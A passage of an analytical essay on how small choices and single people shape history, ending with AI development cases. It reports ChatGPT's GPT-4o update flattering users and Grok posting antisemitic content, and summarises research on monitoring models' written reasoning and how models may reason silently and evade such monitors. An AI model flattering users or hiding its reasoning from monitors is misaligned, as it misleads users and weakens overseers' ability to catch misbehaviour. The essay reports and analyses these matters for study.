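Subsidies become less effective in the same way. Once A is 100 sales ahead, even buyers who naturally prefer B are 8 units better off with A, so a subsidy for B of less than 8 units changes nobody's choice. Arthur (1989) likewise concluded in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that standard taxes and subsidies cannot easily move an economy off a path once it has locked in.

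The Pólya urn is a milder version of the process, in which popularity brings more popularity but neither side has to win outright. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the next draw has a two-thirds chance of being red.

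After many draws, the share of red balls barely changes. But it can settle anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, so two urns that start the same will usually end with different shares. The early draws affect the final share most. Drawing red instead of blue on the first draw raises the expected final share of red from one third to two thirds. The same change on the 100th draw raises it by about one percentage point, and on the 1,000th by about a tenth of a point.

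It is harder to say how often real technologies behave like this. Arthur's best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which Christopher Sholes designed in 1873 to stop his machine's typing bars from jamming. Employers bought it, typists learned it, and other manufacturers had to copy it. Arthur mentions a report that a rival layout from 1932 is 35% faster, though other economists have since disputed the evidence. He also suggests that petrol cars overtook steam cars because one or two petrol designs were temporarily better between 1896 and 1898. He cites a 1970 study which found that a modern steam engine could weigh about the same as a conventional car engine and cost no more to fuel. But a design on paper can't show how steam cars would have turned out after 70 years of development. The Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns* gives a more recent example, describing Facebook's contest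 with Myspace as one that an early lead could decide.

Arthur's basic model leaves out price competition and limits to the benefits of popularity, both of which matter for AI. Nobody owns A or B in the model, so no company can cut its price to catch up. The benefits of popularity also keep growing. In practice they may level off, and Arthur acknowledges that both technologies can then survive. Lock-in therefore seems more likely for technical standards and software that many other programs depend on than for chatbots that a user can replace in a few minutes.

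### One market, eight histories

History happens only once, so nobody can rerun it to check whether steam cars would win the second time. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) avoided this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running the same market several times. Their 14,341 participants, most from a website popular with teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

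The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to a group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the others among eight separate "worlds", where people also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. They ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world each time. The songs appeared in random positions the first time, and in a list ordered by downloads in that world the second time.

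In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in every world than among people who chose independently. A song's success also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Cornell Alumni Magazine's *It's Complicated* quotes Duncan Watts, one of the researchers, on a song that came first in one world and fortieth in another. Quality still mattered, if popularity in the independent group is a fair measure of it. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could rank almost anywhere.

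Both inequality and unpredictability were greater in the second experiment. Salganik and colleagues attribute this to stronger social influence, but popular songs were also easier to find, and 74% of participants were female, compared with 36% in the first experiment. Neither difference affects the comparison between worlds and independent listeners within each experiment, because participants were assigned at random.

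False popularity can start the same process. For *Leading the Herd astray*, researchers reversed the songs' true popularity ranking and showed it to 12,207 new participants. Most songs that falsely appeared popular or unpopular later became so, but the reversed ranking as a whole did not come true.

A developer who picks a free AI model from a list that shows downloads is in much the same position as these listeners. In one respect, early luck should matter even more in technology, because a popular programming tool has more users to write guides and fix faults, while a song sounds the same however many people download it. But at least half of the participants listened to no more than one song, and they had nothing to lose by choosing badly, whereas a hospital can test a system for months before buying it. The experiment is therefore a better guide to products that people adopt quickly and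 find hard to judge than to large, careful purchases.

### Offsetting

Some technologies become less attractive as they spread. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as builders run out of good places for dams. Changing one number in the model of A and B produces this effect. Each sale of a technology now takes 0.1 off its value to later buyers, so once A is 21 sales ahead, even people who naturally prefer A buy B, and the lead shrinks. If 200 enthusiasts bought A on principle, their purchases would mainly push later buyers to B, and the market would still divide about equally in the long run.

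Prices offset choices in a similar way. Suppose a university is worried about AI and stops renting 1,000 hours of computing time on AI chips. The price falls slightly, and other customers rent more. In a simple competitive market, the share of the original reduction that survives is

sellers' response ÷ (sellers' response + buyers' response),

where each response is the percentage by which the quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. This month sellers can't change the number of chips they have, so their response is 0, and other customers take all 1,000 hours. Over several years sellers can build fewer data centres. If their response is then twice as large as the buyers', two thirds of the reduction survives, or about 667 hours.

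Employers and competitors can fill gaps too. If an engineer refuses a task, the employer may have a 90% chance of finding someone else who does it 95% as well. The refusal then reduces the expected value of the work by 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 14.5%. Similarly, if a company holds back a product, a competitor may launch one.

Offsetting is often incomplete, however, and what remains can still add up. If other people undo 90% of the effect of every choice, a million choices still have the effect of 100,000. Offsetting also depends on someone being willing to fill the gap. If many engineers share the first engineer's objection, the chance of finding a substitute might fall from 90% to 50%, and the employer would then lose 52.5% of the value of the work with each refusal. People who consider only their own refusal, and assume that substitutes will always be available, can therefore underestimate what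 they could achieve together.

Offsetting also has benefits, since it removes mistakes as readily as good deeds. In Arthur's model, accidents of timing fade when returns diminish, and the market reaches an efficient mix of the two technologies. Similarly, a reviewer can catch a colleague's error. To be safe, an organisation needs strong ways to offset errors, even though they also make it harder for one employee to change anything.

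### The lost railway to Ithaca

Small choices can add up without cancelling out and still produce a result that nobody wanted. In the 1950s, the small city of Ithaca, New York, had passenger trains that were slow and uncomfortable but ran in all weathers. Travellers went by car, bus or plane when they could, and relied on the train when they could not. Because they so often travelled another way, the railway earned too little to continue the service. It ended the service in May 1959, to the travellers' dismay.

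The Cornell economist Alfred Kahn called this the "tyranny of small decisions" in a 1966 article quoted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016). Each traveller decided only how to make one trip, but the company had to decide whether to run the service at all. It could judge demand only from ticket sales, which reflected how often people used the train but not how much they valued having it available on a bad day. Kahn argued that if a hundred consumers each pick an option, it doesn't follow that they "would have voted for that outcome".

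To use invented numbers, suppose a railway loses $200,000 a year, and 10,000 residents would each pay $30 a year to keep it running, or $300,000 in total. If they covered the loss, they would still be $100,000 better off than without the trains. But on any fine day the car is quicker, and one more ticket would not save the service, so everyone drives and the railway closes. The residents needed a different choice, such as whether to buy an annual pass that would keep the service going, rather than more careful thought about each trip.

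Kahn's test of this kind was whether people would have pledged more each year, in prepaid tickets, than they actually spent on the train. He believed they would, but he had asked only himself. People can be dismayed at a closure without having been willing to pay to prevent it, and they often say they would pay for things that they later don't buy. Ithaca therefore clearly illustrates how the mechanism works, but it is weak evidence of how often it does harm.

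The ecologist William Odum found the same pattern in environmental damage, including the loss of good farmland and the mismanagement of the Florida Everglades (*Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, 1982). Between 1950 and 1970, the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half their marshland through hundreds of separate conversions, although nobody had decided to destroy that much. Odum wanted people to make such decisions at a level high enough to see their combined effect, but he recognised that large organisations have their own bureaucracy and politics.

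A department that can no longer work without an AI system may have got there in the same way. Each employee who lets the system draft a routine report saves an hour, and no one asks whether the office should still have people in five years who can write one.

### Where small choices accumulate

Centola and colleagues' experiment suggests that effects must also last. The failed minorities won converts, but every convert eventually went back to the old name. If a campaign persuades ten people a week to record the faults they find in AI systems, but half of those already doing so give up each week, it will never have more than 20 people recording faults. If only a tenth gave up each week, it could reach 100. Making the habit that much easier to keep would achieve as much as recruiting five times as many people.

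Small choices add up only if their effects last, most of them push in the same direction, and other people don't fully offset them. Where people act only once enough others have, the choices must also prompt the next person to act, and where there are increasing returns, they must come before lock-in.

One decision can meet these conditions in one respect and fail them in another. An engineer who leaves a company may be easy to replace, so that the work goes on almost unchanged. But the departure may also persuade a hesitant colleague to object, and others may follow. To estimate the effect of leaving, the engineer would have to know the labour market and the colleagues' thresholds for objecting, and the thresholds are much harder to observe.

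## How much do single people and single decisions change history?

Sometimes one person can change an outcome without waiting for anyone to follow. Ilija Lichkovski, in his reply to the Mechanize essay, holds that history depends on such cases. He thinks the essay wrongly treats influence as evenly spread over people and moments, when it actually follows a *power law*, in which a few cases are far larger than the rest. A couple of members do most of the work in a group project, a handful of scientists produce most scientific progress, and a few moments determine what happens for decades. A long history contains many such moments, so he expects possible histories to diverge over time.

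Lichkovski ends by saying that every ordinary contribution, even a blog post, slightly shifts the odds of what happens next. But some contributions shift the odds vastly more than others, and his main examples are two Soviet officers.

### Petrov and Arkhipov

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that five American nuclear missiles were approaching. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this a false alarm. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped depth charges around a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. Lichkovski writes that one officer on board, Vasili Arkhipov, cast the only vote against firing it.

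He also writes that Petrov would have triggered full retaliation by following protocol, which is too strong. Petrov controlled no missiles. He reported to superiors, and the country's leaders would still have had to decide whether to retaliate. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that nobody could have ordered a nuclear strike based on a single warning system, because other sources, such as ground radar, would have had to confirm the attack. Russia has an interest in saying so. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear weapons, believed that the Soviet Union expected an attack in 1983 and was ready to retaliate very quickly. Nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done if Petrov had reported an attack.

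The evidence for the story of Arkhipov's vote is weaker. It rests largely on the recollections of Vadim Orlov, another officer on board, which became widely known about 40 years later. Orlov said that the captain ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, then consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. In this account, Arkhipov helped calm the captain but did not outvote anyone. Other veterans of the flotilla have doubted that the captain came so close to firing.

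Given these doubts, we probably can't credit either man alone with preventing a war, but each man's choice may still have mattered enormously. Suppose that if Petrov had reported the alarm as a real attack, the chance of nuclear war would have risen by only 2 percentage points, and that the war would have killed 500 million people. His judgement then saved 10 million lives on average, even though there would very probably have been no war if he had made the opposite judgement.

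Rules also helped to create this influence. If a captain under pressure has a 50% chance of wanting to fire and decides alone, the chance of firing is 50%. If three officers must agree, and each independently has the same 50% chance, it falls to 0.5³, or 12.5%. Whoever writes such a rule makes it possible for any one officer to prevent a launch later by refusing. Real officers influence one another, so the protection would be weaker than this calculation suggests.

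### How much would a power law leave for everyone else?

Lichkovski doesn't say how steep his power law is, and the steepness determines how large a share the top people hold. In the standard model, the Pareto distribution, the top fraction p of people hold a share pᵏ of the total, so a smaller k means more concentration. Under the familiar rule that the top 20% hold 80%, 0.2ᵏ = 0.8, which makes k about 0.139. The top 1% then hold 0.01^0.139, or about 53%.

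| Share held by the top 20% | Share held by the top 1% | Share held by the other 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 23% | 77% |
| 80% | 53% | 47% |
| 90% | 74% | 26% |

In the middle row, a member of the top 1% has about 110 times as much influence as the average person outside it, but the other 99% together still hold nearly half of the total. So even if influence is very unequal, small choices can matter a great deal together.

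However, influential people may push in opposite directions. Take a million people with an average influence of one unit each, distributed as in the middle row. The top 10,000 hold about 528,000 units and the rest hold 472,000. Suppose influence is equal within each group. If everyone chose a direction by tossing a coin, the typical net effect would be about 5,300 units for the top group and 470 for the rest. But if 51% of the larger group pushed one way and 49% the other, its net effect would be about 9,400 units, more than the typical effect of the top group.

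Nobody has measured how influence on history is distributed. Researchers can measure success, such as wealth or citations, but success can be very unequal without showing who made a difference. In the music experiment by Salganik and colleagues, a few songs got most of the attention in every group of listeners, but the songs often differed between groups. To find out how much depends on a particular person, researchers need to see what happens when chance removes that person.

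### Leaders who died in office

Countries often change leaders because the economy is doing badly, so simply comparing growth before and after a change of leader would be misleading. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. They found 57 such deaths between 1945 and 2000 with enough growth data, and compared the country's average growth in the five years before each death with its average in the five years after.

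They did not ask whether growth rose or fell, since the death of a good leader should reduce it and the death of a bad one should increase it. On average it hardly changed. They asked instead whether the changes, in either direction, were larger than each country's usual fluctuations. The variance of the changes was 1.312 times what those fluctuations alone would produce. In their model this ratio, J, depends on the effect of leaders as follows:

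J = 1 + Tθ²/σ²

Here T is the five years over which they averaged growth, σ is the usual variation in annual growth (about 6 percentage points), and θ is the effect of a leader one standard deviation better than average. Solving for θ gives 6 × √(0.312/5), or about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. Over ten years, that would make an economy about 16% larger.

This estimate assumes that a leader's quality is unrelated to the successor's. If successors tend to resemble the leaders they replace, the true effect is larger. The statistical evidence is fairly good but not overwhelming. If leaders made no difference, a result at least this strong would occur about 6% of the time on one test and 2% on the other. Jones and Olken also applied the tests to dates five and six years before the deaths and found nothing unusual, as expected if the deaths caused the changes.

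The effect was larger in autocracies, at about 2.1 percentage points, while the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Among autocracies, it was largest in those that lacked political parties or a legislature. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9% a year after his death. Jones and Olken acknowledge that any single case like this may be a coincidence.

*History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2020) found a similar pattern among European monarchs from the 10th to the 18th century. Monarchs inherited their thrones regardless of ability, and centuries of marriage between relatives made some of them less able, more or less by chance. The study used how closely a ruler's parents were related to isolate the effect of ability. More able rulers improved the performance of their states, but not where parliaments limited their power.

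Economists still disagree about how much leaders affect growth in democracies. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated each leader's contribution separately and found that leaders account for at least as much variation in growth in democracies as in autocracies. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, shuffled the order of each country's leaders 1,000 times and checked how well growth matched the leaders' terms. The real order matched growth better than all but three of the shuffled ones, but Berry and Fowler found little evidence of an effect in countries that had always been democracies.

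Even a clear finding of no effect there would not prove that democratic leaders are powerless. As Berry and Fowler point out, democracies may choose leaders of similar quality, so replacing one with another changes little. A study of growth can also miss other effects. In the same research, American governors had no detectable effect on incomes or employment but did affect how much revenue their states raised.

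Berry and Fowler estimate that differences between leaders explain about 24% of the variation in economic growth within countries. That is a lot for one office, but most of the variation has other causes. Easterly and Pennings found that few leaders had an effect large enough to distinguish from chance, so it is also hard to say which ones deserve the credit.

Company leaders may matter less than national ones. Berry and Fowler found little evidence that chief executives affect their firms' performance. This is a weak reason to doubt that whoever runs a frontier AI company must have a decisive influence. They studied mostly ordinary companies, and a founder who controls the shareholder vote has more freedom than most chief executives. Two leaders might also earn similar profits while taking very different risks with other people's safety.

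### When an assassin misses

Whether a bullet hits its target is partly luck. In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Jones and Olken used that luck to study political institutions. They collected 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded, and compared what happened after the successes with what happened after the failures.

Jones and Olken found that a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt failed. The deaths of democratic leaders made no comparable difference. They also found effects on the intensity of small conflicts, and concluded that small sources of randomness can have "a pronounced effect on history".

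The study compares successful assassination attempts with failed ones, so it does not show what would have happened without an attempt. An autocrat who survives may arrest opponents and tighten control, in which case part of the 13-point difference comes from failed attempts making democracy less likely. Most assassinations of autocrats did not lead to democracy, and because the result is an average, nobody could have used it to predict what a particular assassination would do.

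Both the deaths and the assassinations show that individuals matter most where institutions leave them free to act. How concentrated influence is therefore depends partly on earlier choices about parties, parliaments and courts. But limits on leaders restrain good ones as well as bad ones. Jones and Olken suggest that democratic institutions might have prevented Samora Machel's disastrous policies in Mozambique, but might also have held back Deng Xiaoping's successful ones in China.

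### When a star scientist dies

In science, a small number of researchers receive a very large share of the funding and citations. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happened in the life sciences when such researchers died while still active. They identified 12,935 elite researchers, about 5% of the profession, of whom 452 had died this way. They then compared 3,076 narrow fields in which those 452 had worked against 31,142 similar fields whose elite researchers were still alive.

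After a death, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the field, relative to the comparison fields, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Because collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers before the death, the total rose by about 5%, though this increase is too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

The star's death therefore changed who worked in the field, and on what ideas, more than it changed how much work they did. Most of the additional papers came from scientists in other fields, who drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited. These outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had kept them out by controlling money or journals. After the death, the star's close collaborators could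 still discourage outsiders, especially when they helped decide who got funding.

The study does not show that science would be better off without its stars. The newcomers did not publish more overall, so their new papers partly replaced work they would have done elsewhere, and nobody knows how valuable that work would have been. The stars had also often built up the fields themselves. Azoulay and colleagues measured what happened when a star left late in a career, not what would have happened if the star had never existed.

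They also warn against applying the result to other kinds of research. Where scientists need expensive, specialised equipment, the people who control access to it may favour insiders as successors. Training a frontier AI model needs such equipment, so a leading researcher's departure might create fewer opportunities for outsiders than it did in biology.

### Critical junctures

Influence can be concentrated in short periods as well as in a few people. A *critical juncture* is a short period when actors have an unusually wide range of choices and those choices have unusually large lasting effects. *Agency in Politics* illustrates the idea with a pendulum that swings above three magnets until it stops at one of them. From some starting points, the slightest touch changes where it stops, while from others even a hard push does not.

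One of the essay's examples is the Austrian emperor Franz Joseph. If he had given Italy some disputed territory in 1913, Italy might have joined the First World War on Austria's side, and the war might have gone differently. The same concession twenty years earlier or later might have changed very little.

Power can remain spread among many people during a critical juncture. In the contest between technologies A and B, the period before lock-in was critical, but no buyer was more powerful than the others. In Petrov's case, by contrast, very few people could act at the critical moment.

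The pendulum also shows why such moments are hard to use. When a touch can change the result, a slightly different touch may change it again, so people can have a great deal of influence without knowing what effect it will have. *Agency in Politics* recommends "tilting the board", or making good outcomes more likely across many possible crises. Constitutional checks, for example, can make a dictatorship less likely, though they cannot rule one out. People can also prepare proposals and build networks while little is changing, then offer the proposals when a crisis comes. Many of these proposals will fail, as the plan for a union of France and Britain did.

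Junctures are much easier to recognise afterwards. If leaders had real alternatives in 100 crises, and ten of those crises led to lasting change, someone living through one of the 100 would have only a 10% chance of seeing such change. But a historian who works backwards from those ten changes will find a moment of open choice every time, and could easily conclude that such moments usually transform history.

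To avoid this mistake, historians have to include the crises that came to nothing. They can look for evidence from the time showing that leaders seriously considered other options and had the means to carry them out. Defining a juncture by the options available, and not by whether anything changed, also allows near misses to count. Petrov's night could then be a juncture even though life went on as before.

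The same test applies to claims that AI is at a critical juncture now. Anyone who makes such a claim should be able to name the choice, who can make it, and what would make its effects hard to reverse. Otherwise, any later change will seem to confirm the claim, and if nothing changes, people will probably forget it.

### Inventions without heroes

Historians of technology have often given great individuals less credit than historians of war and politics have. S. C. Gilfillan wrote that he saw no sign that any individual's genius had been necessary to any important invention. Donald Cardwell declared that the "hero-engineer is no longer acceptable", because a long series of minor innovations lies behind every supposedly major one. The historian G. Pascal Zachary quotes both in Technology and Society's *Do Individuals Matter in the Shape and Direction of Technological Change?* (2025), where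 he tries to give individuals and teams the credit they deserve.

Zachary describes three ways in which people might matter:

- A charismatic leader, in the sense of the sociologist Max Weber, inspires others to follow. Zachary's examples are Steve Jobs of Apple and Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb.
- An entrepreneur, as the economist Joseph Schumpeter used the word, takes risks to turn an untried technical possibility into a product.
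- A team of ambitious specialists improves a design by arguing about it.

In his essay, Zachary asks whether anyone can really think of Jobs as a replaceable cog, and reports that few people who worked with Jobs would. Those colleagues can describe his influence on Apple, but they saw only the history that included him, so their experience doesn't establish what phones people would be using today without him. Zachary calls the essay a provocation, not a direct argument that individuals are decisive.

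Even if somebody was bound to make an invention, as Gilfillan argues, individuals can still affect its form, timing and control. The study of star scientists fits this pattern, since papers kept appearing after a star's death but took up different ideas. Cardwell's minor innovations are also the work of people. If a major invention needs hundreds of them, the credit for it belongs to many people instead of one hero.

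Zachary's best evidence is for the importance of teams. For his book *Showstopper*, he followed about 250 people at Microsoft in the early 1990s as they wrote Windows NT, an operating system with 5.6 million lines of code. Their leader, David Cutler, was forceful, but no one person could have written or checked that much code. The book's title is the programmers' word for an error that can halt the whole program.

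## What do researchers and engineers decide in their daily work, and how far does it reach?

Technical staff at AI companies also work in large teams on products that no one person could check, and their choices reach the public quickly. OpenAI launched a model called GPT-4o in May 2024 and gave it five major updates in the following year. According to OpenAI, an update often combines many minor adjustments that staff have tested separately. They make such choices at five main points:

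- They choose the data. People write some of the examples of ideal answers, and existing models write others.
- They choose the reward signals and decide how heavily each one counts.
- They set the default behaviour, partly through a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives along with each user's message.
- They design the tests and decide which results can stop a launch. At OpenAI in early 2025, tests for direct harm by malicious users could stop one, while tests for deception and invented facts mostly tracked progress.
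- They decide what to publish about a change. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be subtle, so it didn't announce it in advance.

Even a minor default matters when a product has many users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when the GPT-4o update came out, and that the company offered them a single default personality. A change that harmed one user in 10,000 would have harmed 50,000 people.

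### How ChatGPT came to flatter its users

For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o, each made in a slightly different way. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that OpenAI tested the few versions that scored best for intelligence and safety on some of its users. The winner was a version that staff called HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

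OpenAI believes that the new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, together with several other changes in HH's training, weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. An invented example shows how harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose a user asks about a bad business idea, and the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one. The main signal scores the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while users' clicks score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the clicks make up a share w of the total score, the totals are:

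- honest answer: 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w = 0.8 − 0.3w
- flattering answer: 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The honest and flattering answers score equally when w, the weight on clicks, is one third. At 25%, the honest answer wins by 0.05. One engineer raises the weight to 30%, and the honest answer still wins by 0.02. A colleague then adds another five points, and the flattering answer wins by 0.01. Either change alone would have passed a test. A real model learns from many prompts, each with its own tipping point, so flattery would spread from topic to topic instead of appearing everywhere at once.

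Users therefore helped to train HH, though probably few of them knew it. A single click has almost no effect on a model, but clicks tend to favour agreeable answers, and that tendency adds up over millions of clicks. Like the railway passengers in Ithaca, each user judged one case at a time, and nobody asked them whether they wanted a chatbot that flattered everyone.

The user trial then measured approval again, which the new signal had rewarded. Suppose two checks each miss a fault 20% of the time. If they are independent, both miss it only 4% of the time, but if both rely on what users like, they may both miss it almost 20% of the time.

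OpenAI had a more independent check. A team called Model Behavior tried each version by hand, in what staff called a "vibe check", and thought that HH felt off. OpenAI writes that some testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged flattery during hands-on testing. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss the flattery. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. OpenAI also had no launch test for *sycophancy*, the technical term for this kind of flattery, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

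Whoever made the final decision weighed the testers' impressions against good numbers and went with the numbers. HH reached all users on Friday 25 April. People immediately complained about its absurd praise, and one user who jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" was told the idea had potential. On Sunday night, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

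| Choice | Who made it | Could a different choice have kept HH from the public? |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking thumbs-up on a flattering answer | Each user | No |
| Giving clicks so much weight in training | Engineers | Possibly |
| Going without a sycophancy test | Many people, over several years | Possibly |
| Saying that HH felt off | Each tester | Not without the power to stop a launch |
| Launching HH | Whoever approved the update | Yes |

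The launch was the decisive choice, at least for what users saw that weekend. The weighting of the clicks may have been decisive too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams identified it as the cause, but in a published explanation that it called an early assessment, OpenAI attributed the problem to several changes.

But the decision to launch HH affected ChatGPT's level of flattery for only about four days. If OpenAI had held HH back, users would have kept GG, the version from late March that they got back after the rollback. GG was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that "the last couple of" updates had this fault, but the company did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back further. Other choices therefore determined how much ChatGPT flattered people for months. The launch may even have shortened that period,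 because the public embarrassment led OpenAI to hurry its work on sycophancy tests.

An earlier choice had made HH more likely to win. In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT, which some staff thought irrelevant to a research laboratory. By April 2025, the share of people who came back each day or week had become an important measure, and a flattering model could do well on it even if nobody favoured flattery.

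Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Three of them died. The reporting can't establish how many of these crises the chatbot caused, and HH, the version that made headlines, was available too briefly to explain most of them. But the reporting suggests that GG's flattery, which was milder and lasted longer, deserved more attention than HH.

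Afterwards, OpenAI committed to stopping launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the numbers look good. It also added sycophancy tests and promised to describe the known limitations of minor updates. These rules let a tester's remark make more difference, much as requiring several officers to agree lets any one of them prevent a launch. The model that followed in August, GPT-5, was less inclined to validate whatever users said. But the pressure that had favoured HH remained. By October, the head of ChatGPT was telling employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that called for 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

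### Three lines in Grok's instructions

HH took weeks of training and testing to produce, but in July 2025 a few sentences changed another chatbot overnight. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions in public on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's statement that an update on the evening of 7 July accidentally brought some outdated instructions back into use. The next day, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

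Engineers at xAI ran experiments to find out which of Grok's instructions had caused its hateful posts, and blamed three. One was not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The other two were to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Most reviewers would see those two as ordinary style advice, but a chatbot that matches the tone of a hateful thread will write hateful posts.

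If this account is complete, the update was a decisive choice that affected Grok's behaviour for 16 hours, and whoever made it probably didn't realise this. But xAI had an interest in blaming old code. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points out that the company had deliberately changed Grok's published instructions a few days earlier, telling it not to "shy away" from politically incorrect claims. Musk had also been promising for weeks to overhaul the chatbot. On the morning of 8 July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that users were already objecting to the new instructions. The accident and the owner's wishes may both have contributed, and experts told Czopek that Grok's training material probably did too.

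This was at least the third such incident in six months. In February, an employee told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, an unauthorised change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball. xAI then promised that employees would not be able to change the instructions without review. In July, the lines came in through a code change, which the review may not have covered. US lawmakers asked xAI in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) which checks it had actually introduced.

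One employee could change Grok so much because changes to a system prompt take effect without retraining, and xAI had too few checks on them. Bad instructions can be removed just as quickly. OpenAI's first repair to HH was also a change to the system prompt.

### Reasoning that people can read

Users noticed both of these failures within hours, but they would be much less likely to notice a gradual change in how a model reasons. Many models now write out intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and a company can use software to check these steps for signs that a model intends to misbehave. In July 2025, about forty researchers from rival companies and other organisations warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) that companies might lose this ability to monitor reasoning. They gave two reasons why it is possible now. Current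 models need the written text as working memory on hard problems, and they often write out their reasoning on easier ones even though they don't have to.

They argued that the danger lay in ordinary development decisions. An engineer might reward shorter reasoning to save money, or train a model to keep its reasoning free of offensive content. A research team might adopt a design that lets the model do more of its thinking internally. Even training aimed only at improving final answers could change the reasoning, because the same weights often produce both. The people making these decisions might not see them as safety decisions.

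OpenAI researchers later studied several of these influences in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026). They looked at two indirect signs that a model may be hard to monitor: how well it solves problems without writing anything down, and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text after pre-training were also better at reasoning silently, and some design changes also improved silent reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model with reward signals, could increase control over the written reasoning, and so could training on text from other models. The researchers expect monitoring to get harder as models become more capable. They call both signs imperfect, and a model that can reason silently may still write its reasoning down.

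This makes the problem harder than the 2025 warning implied. A company can easily stop punishing a model for what it writes in its reasoning, but it can't as easily stop making models better at predicting text, since that is the purpose of pre-training. Thousands of small improvements then add up to a model that is harder to monitor, even though nobody wants one.

Even so, engineers can limit the harm from some choices. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports tests of three methods for shortening the reasoning of three small models. The written steps mostly became a less faithful account of how the models reached their answers but remained useful for monitoring. Where monitoring suffered, the damage depended on how much shorter the reasoning had become, not on its final length. An engineer who needs to cut costs could therefore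 reduce the damage by shortening the reasoning less. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that extra post-training largely repaired models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and also improved undamaged ones. The results on shortening come from models far smaller than the leading ones, so companies would have to repeat the tests on their own models.

The 2025 paper recommended that companies measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them before releasing a model. Agreement among experts did not determine what their employers would do. In September 2026, TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* reported that OpenAI's newest model seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, called this "extremely concerning". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who also co-wrote it, replied that he wanted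 to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" and blamed confused reporting. OpenAI has not confirmed reports that it deliberately made the reasoning less visible so that the model would be more capable.

### The tests a whole field shares

Korbak and colleagues also wanted companies to agree on standard tests, or *benchmarks*, of monitorability. Benchmarks influence research well beyond the team that writes them, because they define what counts as progress. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) traced which datasets AI researchers used as benchmarks between 2015 and 2020. In a later summary, Koch (2023) puts the sample at 43,140 papers. Researchers working on the same task relied on fewer and fewer datasets, and often borrowed them from other tasks. Across the field, researchers concentrated on datasets from a few elite institutions.

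Benchmarks, like railway gauges, become more useful as more people use them, because results on an unusual dataset are hard to compare with earlier work. One more paper on a popular benchmark therefore changes very little, but a good test of something nobody yet measures can influence thousands of later papers if it appears before the field settles on a standard.

These figures predate ChatGPT, and newer evidence is narrower. *LAND* (2026) covers ten years of research on neuromorphic computing, which imitates the way brains process signals. The median paper it covers cited only one dataset. This suggests that researchers in the field usually test their ideas on very few datasets, but it doesn't show whether they choose the same ones.

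### When models write the code

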